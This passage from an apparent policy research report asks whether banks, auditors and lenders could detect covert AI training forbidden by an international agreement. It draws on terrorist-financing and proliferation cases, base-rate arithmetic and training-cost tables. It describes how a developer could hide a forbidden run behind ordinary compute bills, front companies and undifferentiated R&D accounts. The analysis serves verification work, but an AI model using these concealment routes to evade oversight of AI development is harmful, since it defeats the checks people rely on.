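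Spitzer paid the club through two shell companies. His bank reportedly noticed transfers that did not fit his usual pattern. He had apparently broken larger transfers into smaller amounts and asked the bank to remove his name from one transfer. The bank may also have been more alert because he was a senior politician and so a possible target for bribery. HSBC, which held the shell companies' accounts, found almost nothing about them in its files. FinCEN apparently matched the two banks' reports and passed them to the IRS.

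None of these grounds for suspicion concerned prostitution. One was a departure from the customer's profile, others were signs of concealment, and the companies' empty files raised questions of ownership and identity. A defence lawyer quoted in the press said the government would have been negligent not to follow up such a report about a senior official, if only to rule out bribery or extortion. The investigation, which included wiretaps, revealed the real purpose of the payments. Gordon remarks that anyone familiar with the rules would wonder why Spitzer had not paid the club directly.

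Gordon contrasts the case with an example from a FATF report on terrorist financing. A legitimate charity raised large sums from its local community, and a man who controlled it diverted part of the money to training camps in Pakistan. The charity received domestic transfers and sent international ones to an individual, who passed the money on. The transactions themselves were not suspicious. The only indication of terrorist financing was that the police had reason to believe the man was connected with suspected terrorists.

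The comparison is imperfect, because Spitzer was a public figure and the charity's controller was already under suspicion. But it suggests that Spitzer's payments stood out because they went through shell companies. The charity sent its payments by the obvious route, as an openly financed developer would.

### What an alert would be worth among compute buyers

Even a real difference between violators and honest firms may be of little use if violators are rare. The numbers in this example are invented, since nobody knows the true ones. Suppose the world has 10,000 large buyers of compute, five of them are training forbidden models, and bank software raises an alert on 5% of covert and honest buyers alike.

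Among the 9,995 honest firms, about 500 would receive an alert. Among the five covert developers, the expected number is 5 × 0.05 = 0.25. The probability that a flagged firm is covert is the number of covert firms flagged divided by the number of all firms flagged:

0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 499.75) = 0.0005, or 0.05%.

Before the bank looked at anything, the probability that any given buyer was covert was also 0.05% (5 ÷ 10,000), so the alert has added no information. Inspectors who visited the flagged firms would find, on average, as many covert buyers as inspectors who chose the same number of firms at random.

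If the covert developers hide behind front companies, and signs of hidden ownership raise their alert rate to 60%, the software would flag three of the five on average. It would still flag about 500 honest firms, so the probability that a flagged firm is covert would rise to 3 ÷ 503, or about 0.6%.

| | Covert developers look like honest firms | Covert developers hide their ownership |
|---|---|---|
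| Alert rate, honest firms | 5% | 5% |
| Alert rate, covert developers | 5% | 60% |
| Honest firms flagged | About 500 | About 500 |
| Covert developers flagged, on average | 0.25 | 3 |
| Probability that a flagged firm is covert | 0.05% | 0.6% |
| Probability of flagging at least one of the five | 23% | 99% |

The last row, which assumes that the alerts are independent, shows that the second case is much better than a probability of 0.6% makes it sound. An international inspectorate could visit 500 firms and expect to reach three of the five violators, whereas in the first case 500 visits would probably reach none.

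The burden on honest firms would still be heavy. For half of the flagged firms to be covert in the second case, the software could flag only three of the 9,995 honest firms, a false alarm rate of 0.03% instead of 5%. That would require a much more specific signal than an unusual owner. Both probabilities also depend on the assumed number of covert developers. They would be roughly ten times as high with 50 among the 10,000 buyers, but an alert that fired equally often on covert and honest firms would still not help distinguish them.

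Under the proposal to report every large hardware purchase, the alert rate would be 100% for everyone, so the probability for each firm on the list would again be 0.05%.

Large purchases of AI hardware are now so common that size alone is a weak reason for an alert. In January 2026 the research firm Gartner forecast that the world would spend about $1.4 trillion on AI infrastructure that year. In 2025, 10,000 H100s would have cost roughly $300 million, about 0.02% of that sum. Gartner's definition of AI infrastructure is broad, but even if a narrower one reduced the total to a quarter, the purchase would be less than 0.1% of it.

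A few technology companies account for a large part of this spending, however. A bank that serves one of them would treat a $300 million payment to a hardware supplier as routine. The same payment from a company with $50 million in annual revenue would trigger almost any rule in the bank's software, and the company would have to explain where the money came from and why it needed so many chips.

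## Lawful money spent on secret weapons and attacks

With no past cases of covert AI training, the closest precedents are people and governments that hid what they were paying for behind ordinary-looking payments. They include the hijackers of 11 September 2001, buyers of parts for nuclear and missile programmes, a Japanese cult that made nerve gas, and the CIA, which had a ship built in the 1970s in the name of a mining venture.

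### The hijackers' bank accounts

Roth, Greenburg and Wille, staff members of the US government's 9/11 Commission, wrote the most detailed study of how anyone paid for a terrorist plot, *Monograph on Terrorist Financing*. Using classified files and interviews with officials and bankers, they estimated that the 9/11 attacks cost $400,000 to $500,000, of which about $300,000 passed through the hijackers' accounts at American banks over nearly two years.

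Accomplices in Germany and the United Arab Emirates wired about $130,000 of the money, in amounts from $5,000 to $70,000. The hijackers also brought cash and traveller's cheques into the United States, and some used bank cards to draw on accounts abroad. They opened their American accounts in their real names. They typically made a large deposit and then many small withdrawals, as foreign students often do.

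No bank filed a suspicious activity report (SAR) about any of the 9/11 hijackers before the attacks. The 9/11 Commission's staff wrote in their chapter on banks, *Combating Terrorist Financing in the United States*, that "even with benefit of hindsight, none of them should have". This is a strong claim, because investigators who know the outcome can usually find a warning sign that somebody missed.

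The staff did find one or two oddities. A bank branch once refused to cash a cheque for Marwan al-Shehhi, who had shown identity documents with different addresses, and the bank issued a routine internal alert to watch the account for fraud. Paul O'Donoghue, who writes for the trade publication AML Intelligence, reports in *The key lesson from 9/11 for banks* that Khalid al-Mihdhar opened an account in February 2000 with $9,900, slightly less than the reporting limit for cash. A single deposit of that size has many innocent explanations. The addresses raised a question about identity and the deposit at most a question about the reporting limit, but neither question concerned what the men were planning.

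According to the staff, the banks reported nothing because they lacked information that the government had. Banks are in the best position to notice a drug dealer's cash, but the government is in a better position to identify terrorists. American agencies had reason to believe that al-Mihdhar and another future hijacker, Nawaf al-Hazmi, were al-Qaeda operatives. Their banks did not know this and could not have worked it out from the accounts.

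After the attacks, investigators tried to turn the case into a pattern that banks could look for. The FBI found that the hijackers had arrived at banks in groups, described themselves as students, spent much of their money on flight schools and air fares, and received wires from the United Arab Emirates. The staff thought this pattern might help catch another plot exactly like 9/11, but expected the next one to look entirely different. The New York Clearinghouse, a private consortium of the largest banks, worked with government investigators on a general profile of terrorists for two years before giving up.

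FinCEN based its warning signs for human smuggling on thousands of past cases. The September 11 attacks were a single plot by nineteen hijackers, which provided much less to learn from, and the plot's purpose did not have to show in its payments.

In January 2002 FinCEN also tried to describe terrorist fund-raising by publishing five possible cases drawn from real SARs. According to the staff, the suspicious features were those of money laundering, such as structured deposits, and the link to terrorism was that the cases involved "nationals of countries associated with terrorist activity". The staff called profiling by nationality alone unfair and ineffective, because the vast majority of customers who fit the description are innocent. Banks required to look for covert AI training without a usable profile might similarly report chip buyers because of their nationality.

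The staff also looked at two charities in Illinois that the US government designated as supporters of terrorism in 2002. The Benevolence International Foundation received more than $15 million in donations between 1995 and 2000, and the Global Relief Foundation sent $3.2 million abroad in 1999 and $3.7 million in 2000. A bank would see a charity sending money to its offices in poor and war-torn places, as honest charities do. Any diversion to terrorists would probably happen overseas, where the bank could not see it. The staff considered it an open question whether Benevolence had funded al-Qaeda at all, so this example is weaker than that of the hijackers, but it suggests that millions of dollars can go unnoticed if the declared purpose explains them.

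The staff still saw value in bank scrutiny because of its deterrent effect, which they considered significant though impossible to measure. Scrutiny prevents open fund-raising for terrorists and forces their supporters to move money in secret, which is slower, more expensive and riskier. It would do little to deter an openly financed AI developer, which has an accepted reason to make its payments in public.

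### What banks have gained since 2001

Twenty-five years after the attacks, O'Donoghue lists several improvements. Banks identify their customers more thoroughly and look for patterns across many payments, where they once tended to check each one separately. They also know more about who sends and receives wire transfers and share more information with one another. O'Donoghue cites the US government's view that banks helped stop a suspected plot against transatlantic airliners by connecting pieces of information. But O'Donoghue mainly concludes that payments for terrorism still often look like everyday spending.

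FATF's *Comprehensive Update on Terrorist Financing Risks* (2025) draws on answers from 82 delegations and 842 organisations and experts outside government. Small cells and lone attackers now pay for most of their activities with wages, savings, welfare benefits, loans and help from relatives. FATF describes such funding as "intrinsically hard to detect and to obstruct" because nothing about it attracts a bank's attention. In one Lebanese case, a man sold his household furniture and spent about $1,000 of the proceeds on ammunition for an attack in 2019.

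FATF does name some early signs, such as a person suddenly using prepaid cards, payments between individuals or cash machines in ways that disguise where money comes from or goes, or someone known to be unemployed starting to make frequent cash deposits. These signs fit the first premise because they are departures from a customer's profile or attempts to conceal the origin or recipient of money. FATF reports that there are often few or no warning signs before attacks motivated by racism, where the attacker usually pays alone and may already own the weapon. Police find most of the useful financial information after the attack.

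Some extremist groups don't need to hide their fund-raising. If a country has not designated a racist group as terrorist, the group can raise money at concerts and rallies and sell merchandise online, and its finances are lawful unless they are directly linked to an attack. Such a group is more like an openly financed AI developer than most terrorist cases are, because both can trade in public under their own names, and a bank that checked their income would find a real source of revenue.

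FATF also reports that 69% of the countries it and its partner bodies assessed had major or structural deficiencies in investigating, prosecuting and convicting people who finance terrorism. This figure covers the work of police and courts, so it doesn't show how often banks miss terrorist financing. Better policing might improve it considerably without making a lone attacker's payments any easier to spot.

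### Buying for a weapons programme

A state that wants nuclear weapons has to buy specialised equipment, unlike terrorists, who mostly buy ordinary things. Officials call these payments proliferation financing, which covers money for the spread of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and the missiles that deliver them. Most of the equipment is dual-use, meaning it also has civilian uses. For example, the freeze-drying technology used to make instant coffee can also be used in biological weapons research. AI chips are similar, because the same chips can run a lawful chatbot or train a forbidden model.

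Secret weapons programmes are expensive. North Korea, which FATF considers the most serious case, stole $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the company ByBit in February 2025 alone. But individual purchases are often modest, and payments for equipment look like ordinary trade. Kassenova, a nuclear policy researcher, told the US Congress that proliferation financing does not usually involve "strikingly large amounts" (*The Exploitation of the Global Financial System for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 2020).

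Most countries do not effectively apply the financial sanctions that the UN Security Council has imposed to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. FATF (2025) announced in June that only 16% of the countries assessed had shown high or substantial effectiveness in doing so. The full report, *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025), gives a figure of 45% for FATF's own 38 members and 10% for the 156 countries that belong to its regional partner bodies.

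The 16% is the share of countries that received a good grade for acting against people and organisations named by the Security Council, for example by freezing their assets. It is not a detection rate, and nobody knows what share of weapons-related payments banks catch. A country with a top grade could still miss every buyer who is not on the UN's lists. The figure is relevant because checking customers against a list of names is much easier than discovering a customer's hidden purpose, and most countries do even the easier task badly. For large AI developers, the 45% is the better guide because the United States and China both belong to FATF.

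The same report finds that successful investigations and prosecutions "remain scarce in 2025". The obstacles are largely those that FATF described in 2010. Evidence is hard to gather across borders, proliferation financing has no agreed definition, and many countries have not made it a crime. An agreement on AI could avoid some of these problems by defining covert training and requiring every member to punish it, although that would help prosecutors more than banks.

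### What a bank learns from a payment for equipment

Banks seldom learn exactly what their customers are buying. Kassenova (2018), in *Challenges With Implementing Proliferation Financing Controls*, cites a case in which chemical equipment bought in the United States ended up in Syria. The wire transfer described it as "laboratory spare parts". Even when banks finance the trade and handle its paperwork, they may not know who will finally use the goods or what for. A risk manager at a major bank told Kassenova, "We only catch the dumb ones." Kassenova adds that even customs officers, who can open the crate and consult technical experts, often struggle to recognise dual-use goods.

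Banks therefore rely heavily on name screening, in which software compares the parties to a payment with sanctions lists. Kassenova reported in 2018 that it was not unusual for 95% of the matches to be false, often because two people had similar names. In the 2020 testimony, the figure was up to 85%. Even at 95%, five of every 100 matches are genuine, which is far more than a bank could expect from a search for hidden purposes, because somebody else has already identified the suspects.

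Name screening is weak because it depends on that earlier work. The lists contain known proliferators, so they do not help with new ones, or with old ones who trade under a new name. Ganguli and Ernoult (2012) had already argued in *Combating Proliferation Financing* that financial measures could play only a limited role because governments did not give banks up-to-date information they could act on. Both worked for associations of public banks, which have an interest in handing responsibility back to governments. Kassenova, who has no such interest, also complains that information flows mostly from banks to the authorities.

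Screening for goods works less well than screening for names. *Financial crime risk controls* (2023), a paper by a working group of banks at the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), describes the problems banks have when they compare trade documents with official lists of controlled goods. The word "sensor" produces 64 matches in the British lists, including survey equipment for mapping the seabed, while invoices with descriptions as vague as "furniture" match nothing. Banks that tried to use lists published by the authorities in Hong Kong and Singapore got more false matches than they could handle. The ICC concludes that banks do better to screen customers and their trading partners, and that understanding a customer's normal business "is always the key control point".

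Kassenova also advises banks to concentrate on customers and patterns of payment, because they are unlikely ever to judge technical goods confidently. These experts are recommending the profile check, which an openly financed developer would pass.

AI chips are easier for a bank to recognise than most dual-use goods. A bank needs a chemist to tell whether a compound is dangerous, but it needs no expert to recognise a large order from a leading maker of AI chips, provided the invoice is honest. Screening for listed chips would produce fewer absurd matches than screening for the word "sensor", but it would work much like the reports on large purchases that Wasil and colleagues suggest and have the same weakness.

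### Who noticed

FATF's report on weapons procurement includes case studies that governments submitted. Four of them show where the first suspicion came from.

| Case | How the authorities learned of it | What payment records contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Two French companies bought American electronics that reached a sanctioned company in Russia | The French financial intelligence unit had warned banks about a named person and companies; bad press also drew attention | Banks filed SARs after the warning |
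| A Canadian electronics company was suspected of shipping controlled circuits | Police gave the name to the Canadian financial intelligence unit in 2017 | Earlier SARs described transfers from shell companies in tax havens |
| A ship bound for Pakistan in 2020 carried equipment usable for making missile motors | Indian customs officers examined the cargo | None mentioned; a shipping document tied the importer to a missile developer |
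| A trafficker offered nuclear material from Myanmar for sale | An undercover American drug agent was dealing with the trafficker | None mentioned |

In the French and Canadian cases, the financial records were useful once someone had supplied a name. In the other two, people saw the goods. Banks sometimes find the first evidence. Kassenova mentions cases in which a bank uncovered proliferation financing because it noticed signs of money laundering, such as the use of front companies. Someone else still had to establish what was being concealed.

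American experience with export controls fits this pattern. In 2022 FinCEN and the US Commerce Department asked banks to watch for payments that evaded the export restrictions on Russia and Belarus, and to mark their SARs with a special term. In 2023 they issued a similar alert about evasion of export controls worldwide. According to FATF, banks have used the Russia term more often, mainly because the restrictions on Russia and Belarus are broader and easier to recognise in the information banks receive. A bank can see that money or goods are connected with Russia, but whether a shipment to another country breaks an export rule depends on the exact item and its final use.

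Sellers have sometimes noticed suspicious purchases that banks could not detect. In 2006 an Iranian company ordered research equipment from a Norwegian supplier, supposedly for a scientific laboratory. The supplier saw that the equipment was better than a civilian laboratory would need and did not fit the layout of the room. Kassenova describes the seller as unusually attentive. The supplier could detect the problem because someone with technical knowledge could check the order against its declared purpose.

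Checks on declared purpose can also fail when expert officials carry them out. MKS Instruments, an American company, obtained a US export licence to send its subsidiary in China pressure transducers, which can be used in machines that enrich uranium. An employee of the subsidiary had ordered them for supposed Chinese customers but planned to ship them to Iran. The parent company, the subsidiary and the licence were all genuine. A bank examining a payment between the two companies would have had less information than the licensing officials who approved the sale. Because the false statement concerned the final user as well as the use, the case resembles chip smuggling more than covert training by the buyer itself.

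### Aum Shinrikyo

On 20 March 1995, members of the Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 12 people and injuring thousands. Shoko Asahara had founded the movement eight years earlier, and by the time of the attack it had a laboratory, a sarin plant and a network of businesses. Its shops sold cheap computers, and its followers donated their savings. Published estimates put the cost of the plant at about $10 million and the cost of the whole sarin effort at about $30 million.

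Aum needed chemicals in industrial quantities and bought them through companies it controlled. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff study for the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, identifies an Aum member who ran two of the group's affiliated companies. An order from such a company would have looked like business between two firms to a chemical supplier or a bank.

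In 1990, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*, Aum set up its first weapons laboratory and sprayed what it believed to be botulinum toxin near the Japanese parliament and US bases. The spray was harmless and nobody noticed the attack. The National Academies' *International Case Studies* (2024) counts ten chemical attacks by the group between 1990 and 1995. One, in Matsumoto in June 1994, killed seven people and injured more than 500.

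One seller did question Aum about a purchase. Laser Wars' *A Japanese Doomsday Cult's Secret Search for Laser Weapons*, which relies on the Senate's hearings, describes about two weeks of negotiation with a Californian manufacturer over an industrial laser welder worth roughly $400,000. The manufacturer eventually spoke to Aum's "Minister of Science and Technology" in Japan to find out what the machine was for. Aum wanted to operate it from inside a glove box, a sealed chamber, and its answers raised more questions than they settled. Like the Norwegian supplier, the manufacturer had to know how the customer would use the equipment to supply the right version, whereas a bank transferring the $400,000 would have had no such reason to ask.

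Physical evidence and violence exposed the group. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* says Japanese newspapers reported in the winter of 1994–95 that traces of sarin had been found near Aum's commune. On 28 February 1995, members abducted Kiyoshi Kariya, an estate agent whose sister belonged to Aum, to extract money from him. He died soon after. The police were preparing to raid Aum's buildings over the abduction when the group attacked the subway, and they carried out the raids two days later.

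The abduction is also the main reason Aum is an imperfect example of lawful money. Part of the group's income came from crime. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found a "common thread of criminality" that went back almost to Aum's legal registration, including murder, kidnapping and burglary. A company that trained a forbidden model would not need to kidnap anyone, and the police would have had much less reason to visit Aum without such crimes.

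Aum is also a poor test of whether banks can detect this kind of spending. In the early 1990s Japanese law required banks to report suspicious transactions only when these were connected with drug crime, so they had no duty to report a cult's chemical purchases. Today's system might have done better, particularly with the companies that bought the chemicals on Aum's behalf. Much of what researchers know about the programme comes from its own members. CNAS's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study led by the former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, drew on interviews with the group's former leaders, who had more reason to remember the laboratory work than the finances.

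Aum shows that a private organisation with real businesses can pay for a large secret project for years, and that it can get a lot wrong without being exposed. Its early attacks failed, its members committed murder, and its neighbours complained about smells and strange residues after one attempt to spread anthrax in 1993. The authorities had many opportunities to look more closely, and none of the important ones came from a payment.

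### The ship that Howard Hughes pretended to own

The CIA's deep-sea project of the early 1970s is a much closer match in scale. In 1968 a Soviet submarine, K-129, sank in the Pacific northwest of Hawaii, in water about three miles deep. The CIA wanted to raise it for its missiles and codes. That required an enormous ship with lifting equipment no ordinary vessel carried, which the agency could not build without thousands of people noticing.

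The CIA therefore gave the ship a public purpose. The billionaire Howard Hughes agreed to act as the owner, and his company announced that the ship would collect manganese nodules, lumps of metal ore on the ocean floor. A shipyard in Pennsylvania built the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, which was more than 180 metres long. Accounts usually put the project's total cost at about $350 million, or more than $2 billion in today's money. The ship raised part of the submarine in the summer of 1974.

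The cover worked because the declared purpose explained almost everything an outsider could see. Deep-sea mining needed a large ship, heavy lifting gear and long stays over one spot in the ocean. Hughes was rich and eccentric enough to gamble on a new industry. The industry did not yet exist, so there were no competitors whose costs or equipment could show that something was wrong. Soviet crews watched the ship work above the wreck for weeks without realising what it was doing.

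As with Aum, payments did not expose the project. In June 1974 burglars broke into a Hughes office in Los Angeles and took documents, and officials feared that one of them described the project. During the search for the papers, more people in the FBI and the police learned of the project. The *Los Angeles Times* printed a first, partly inaccurate story in February 1975, and the columnist Jack Anderson broadcast the details nationally the following month.

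The comparison with a covert AI developer fails in important ways because the money came from the US government and Hughes was a front for it. The case combined hidden ownership with a false purpose, so the ship belongs with the front companies in the table of eight combinations. After the story broke, Los Angeles County tax officials tried to tax the ship as Hughes's property, and the federal government had to assert that it was the real owner. Modern checks on beneficial owners and the source of funds would at least have examined who owned the ship and who paid for it, although a government that runs a secret project can stop its own investigators from asking.

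Banks also had few duties at the time, since Congress had passed the Bank Secrecy Act, the foundation of the American AML system, only in 1970, and the present system of SARs dates from 1996. No one in the United States was looking for a violation either, because the project, though secret, broke no American rule that banks enforced. The ship does show that a project costing hundreds of millions of dollars can have a commercial explanation good enough to satisfy suppliers, journalists and a rival navy for several years.

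The closest parallel in AI would be a state using a genuine AI company as cover. The company would not need an unusual story like seabed mining, because AI companies now routinely buy large numbers of chips.

### How far the precedents apply to AI

Weapons procurement usually involves parties already on sanctions lists, such as North Korea, Iran and their known agents, and banks detect it largely by looking for those parties behind front companies. No list of covert AI developers exists, so financial intelligence would probably be worse at detecting violations of an AI agreement than it is at detecting weapons procurement, at least at first.

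The known cases are also a biased sample, because people learn about secret projects that failed, ended in violence or leaked. Suppose that 100 companies secretly buy equipment for a weapons programme. Half are front companies, of which investigators discover 50%, and half are genuine businesses with their own money, of which they discover 10%. Investigators would know of 25 front companies and five genuine businesses, so 83% of the known cases would involve a front, although only half of all the cases did. These figures are invented, but the same bias arises whenever fronts are easier to discover than genuine businesses. Anyone who studied only the known cases would overestimate how often violators hide their ownership, and would design the warning signs accordingly.

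Public cases can also understate how often financial intelligence works. Banks must keep SARs confidential and intelligence services rarely explain how they stopped a plot, so some successes never become public, while failures such as 9/11 are famous. It is therefore unsafe to estimate a detection rate from these cases. They can still show that a particular way of hiding a purpose has worked. The 9/11 hijackers' accounts show this most clearly, because investigators later went through every transaction with a strong motivation to find a mistake.

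The main weakness of the hijackers' example is the small sums involved. Their largest wire was $70,000, and transfers of that size are lost among the billions of dollars that move through the banking system every day. Aum's spending on sarin, by the higher estimate, was about 60 times the cost of the 9/11 attacks, and the *Glomar Explorer* cost at least ten times what Aum spent. A forbidden training run could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, a sum comparable to the cost of the ship. But a government paid for the ship, and its supposed owner was one of the richest people in the world. None of these cases shows whether a private company could spend that much of its own revenue on a secret purpose without the strain showing in its accounts.

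## Whether the cost of training gives a developer away

The best objection to the argument about hidden purposes is based on the cost of a forbidden training run, which can be millions or billions of dollars. The argument assumes that an openly financed developer looks normal to its bank and that the forbidden purpose does not change its payments. Both assumptions fail if frontier training costs far more than ordinary business does, because the developer then has to buy much more computing than its customers need.

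Scher and colleagues similarly argue that their agreement is practical to verify because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development takes thousands of them. They mean that inspectors can find and track the chips, which does not establish that a banker or an accountant could recognise the payment for them.

### Visible payments and distinguishing payments

A payment is visible if someone outside the company has a record of it, and distinguishing if covert developers make such payments more often than honest companies with the same declared business. Every large purchase of compute is visible, because a supplier issues an invoice and a bank transfers the money. Whether it is also distinguishing depends on the buyer.

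Suppose a chain of bakeries pays a cloud provider $20 million. Almost no bakery has such a bill, so the payment strongly suggests that something is wrong, though it could be fraud rather than AI training. The same payment would be normal for a company that sells an AI coding assistant, so an alert would add no information, as in the base-rate example.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes a case in which cost could give a developer away. It suggests that a large AI developer might arouse suspicion by saying that it had used $1 billion worth of computing to simulate the weather. The claim would be suspicious because the sum does not fit the stated use. Few people would find the sum odd if the company said that it had spent the money on running a popular chatbot.

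The amount of compute a company uses is better evidence of innocence than of guilt. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) points out that data centre operators know how much compute each customer uses, which can rule out some kinds of development. A company that has used only 100,000 chip-hours in total cannot have trained a model with 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten million chip-hours would be enough, but honest competitors of the same size could have used that much too.

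### What a run costs at each threshold

The rent for a training run depends on how fast the chips work and how much an hour on one of them costs. An H100 rarely reaches its rated speed during training because it spends part of its time waiting for data. A reasonable estimate of its effective speed is 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that the final run of V3, the model on which it built R1, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. If the run used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure Scher and colleagues give for R1, each chip averaged 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which supports the estimate.

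For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the calculation is:

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ chip-seconds, or about 694,000 chip-hours.

At $2 an hour, that would cost about $1.4 million. Prices are now higher. An H100 rented for $2.95 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports $2.74 from an October index of actual transactions and a median advertised price of $3.53. At these prices, the run would cost between $1.9 million and $2.5 million.

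| Compute used | H100 chip-hours | Rent at $2.95 an hour | H100s needed to finish in four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 69,000 | $0.2 million | 24 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 694,000 | $2 million | 240 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.9 million | $20 million | 2,400 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 69 million | $205 million | 24,000 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 694 million | $2 billion | 240,000 |

Published proposals would ban training runs above 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP. The table includes a row for 10²³ because, according to the comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues also forbids post-training (further training of an existing model) above that amount. A company could break this rule for about $200,000, which is less than many AI engineers earn in a year.

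These figures could be too high. The draft agreement's numbers imply 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which an H100 can sustain in training only with less precise arithmetic. At that speed, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $8 million, close to the $7 million that *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimated. At either speed, each step up the table multiplies the cost by ten, so the threshold affects the cost far more than the assumptions do.

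Prices also change over time. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, lists an average of $6.62 an hour for the second half of 2023 and $2.80 for November 2025. The rent for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP therefore fell from about $4.6 million to $1.9 million in two years. Contract prices then rose from $1.50–$2.05 an hour in January 2026 to $2.10–$2.70 in April.

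The decline in the compute needed for AI development matters more in the long run. If reaching a given level of ability takes a third as many operations each year, governments would have to lower the threshold at the same rate to keep forbidding it. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would drop to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years, and the cheapest violation would cost $2.3 million at today's rental prices instead of $20 million. Cost would therefore become a weaker signal the longer the agreement lasted.

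### What the rent leaves out

The table gives the cost of one successful run. Heim and Koessler note that their estimates cover only the final large run and exclude staff and any compute used outside pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. DeepSeek likewise said that its figure for V3 excluded earlier research and experiments. Developers try many small versions before a large run, and some large runs fail. They also buy or license data, or hire people to write it.

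OpenAI spent about $34 billion in 2025, including roughly $19 billion on research and development, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). At today's prices, renting the computing power for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about a ninth of that research budget. But OpenAI develops many products at once, so its budget is not a good guide to what a single covert project would need.

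A rough calculation can show which costs matter at each scale. Suppose that experiments, failed runs and data cost three times as much as the final run, and that the developer employs 100 specialists for a year at $500,000 each. Both assumptions are invented. The whole project would then cost about $58 million if the final run used 10²⁴ FLOP, $132 million at 10²⁵, $870 million at 10²⁶ and $8.2 billion at 10²⁷.

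Salaries make up 86% of the total cost at the lowest threshold and less than 1% at the highest. A team of 100 is probably too large for the smallest project and too small for the largest. More importantly, an existing AI company already employs people with these skills, and its payroll would not change if some of them worked on a forbidden model. The additional cost at 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore be closer to $8 million than to $58 million.

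A developer that bought its chips would pay more upfront. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, the 240 chips needed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in four months would cost $7.5 million, and the 240,000 needed for 10²⁷ would cost $7.5 billion. The developer could then use the chips for other work, as an honest company would.

### Comparison with ordinary bills

Large companies pay cloud bills of this size for purposes unrelated to frontier training. Before it went public in 2017, Snap, which owns the messaging app Snapchat, disclosed that it had committed to spend $2 billion on Google's cloud services over five years. The ride-hailing company Lyft disclosed in 2019 that it would spend at least $300 million on Amazon's cloud services over three years.

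The final run at 10²⁴ FLOP would have used about a week of Lyft's minimum commitment, and the run at 10²⁵ about ten weeks. The run at 10²⁶ would have cost about half of one year's spending under Snap's contract, and the run at 10²⁷ would have taken the entire five-year commitment. These are old contracts for ordinary computing, and AI companies' bills have since grown much larger.

Training runs above the proposed thresholds cost more, which makes them harder for a business to absorb. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that some large corporate projects, such as oil fields and gas terminals, have cost $20 billion to $50 billion, but it describes a cluster and training run costing hundreds of billions of dollars as "betting the company". Lenders, shareholders and journalists would ask what such an investment was for. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP costs much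 less than that, even with a generous allowance for research.

### Too few customers for the chips

A more careful version of the objection is that a company's revenue might reveal a secret training run. If the company says it buys compute to serve customers but uses much of it for the run, it should have fewer customers than its compute bill implies, and an accountant might notice the gap.

A company that rented 10,000 H100s for a year, supposedly to serve customers, would pay about $258 million for 87.6 million chip-hours. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use 0.8% of those hours, a run of 10²⁵ would use 8%, and a run of 10²⁶ would use 79%.

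A secret run of 10²⁶ would leave the company able to serve only about a fifth of the customers its bill suggests, and its accounts would show very poor returns. To notice a run of 10²⁵, the accountant would have to see that revenue per chip-hour was 8% lower than it should have been. Nobody outside the company knows the right figure, which depends on how many chips sit idle at quiet times, how efficient the software is and what the company charges. OpenAI's recent recovery, for example, was partly due to "aggressive price cuts", according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). An 8% price cut would have the same effect on revenue per chip-hour as the secret run.

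The comparison also assumes that the company attributes all its compute to customers, but it could openly assign some to research. An accountant would then need technical advice to judge whether the research budget was too large for the research the agreement permits.

### What auditors, lenders and investors see

An auditor checks whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances. For a cloud contract, this means checking that the supplier exists, that the invoices match the payments and that the company has put the cost in the right category. Renting computers for a forbidden training run is a research and development cost, so recording it as one would be accurate. American accounting rules require a company to report its total research costs, but not to list them by project. The developer could therefore hide the purpose of the run without misstating any figure in its accounts.

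The developer would still have to lie to its auditor. Managers normally sign a letter confirming that they have told the auditor about any known breach of the law that could affect the accounts. If covert training were illegal, that letter would be false, and the people who signed it would be taking a personal risk. American law also requires the auditors of listed companies to follow up any information suggesting an illegal act. That duty would help if an employee told an auditor about the run, or if an auditor came across a document describing it. It would be less useful for raising suspicion in the first place, because the payments would look correct.

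The records that could show whether a company has trained a model covertly are usually kept outside its financial accounts. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), frontier companies probably track their compute carefully to control costs and plan ahead, since pre-training requires months of planning and reserved hardware. Estimates based on spending would not show in detail how a company used its compute. Scher and Thiergart propose that data centres keep compute records for inspectors and show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. Financial auditors have little reason to ask for these records.

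A lender wants to know what it could seize if the borrower failed to repay, so its files may describe hardware precisely. EconoTimes reported in November on documents filed in China that show an Nvidia rack as security for a $14 million loan. The documents link the rack to a Shanghai site connected with the company Megaspeed. Such records can help inspectors find undeclared chips, but they don't show what the chips compute.

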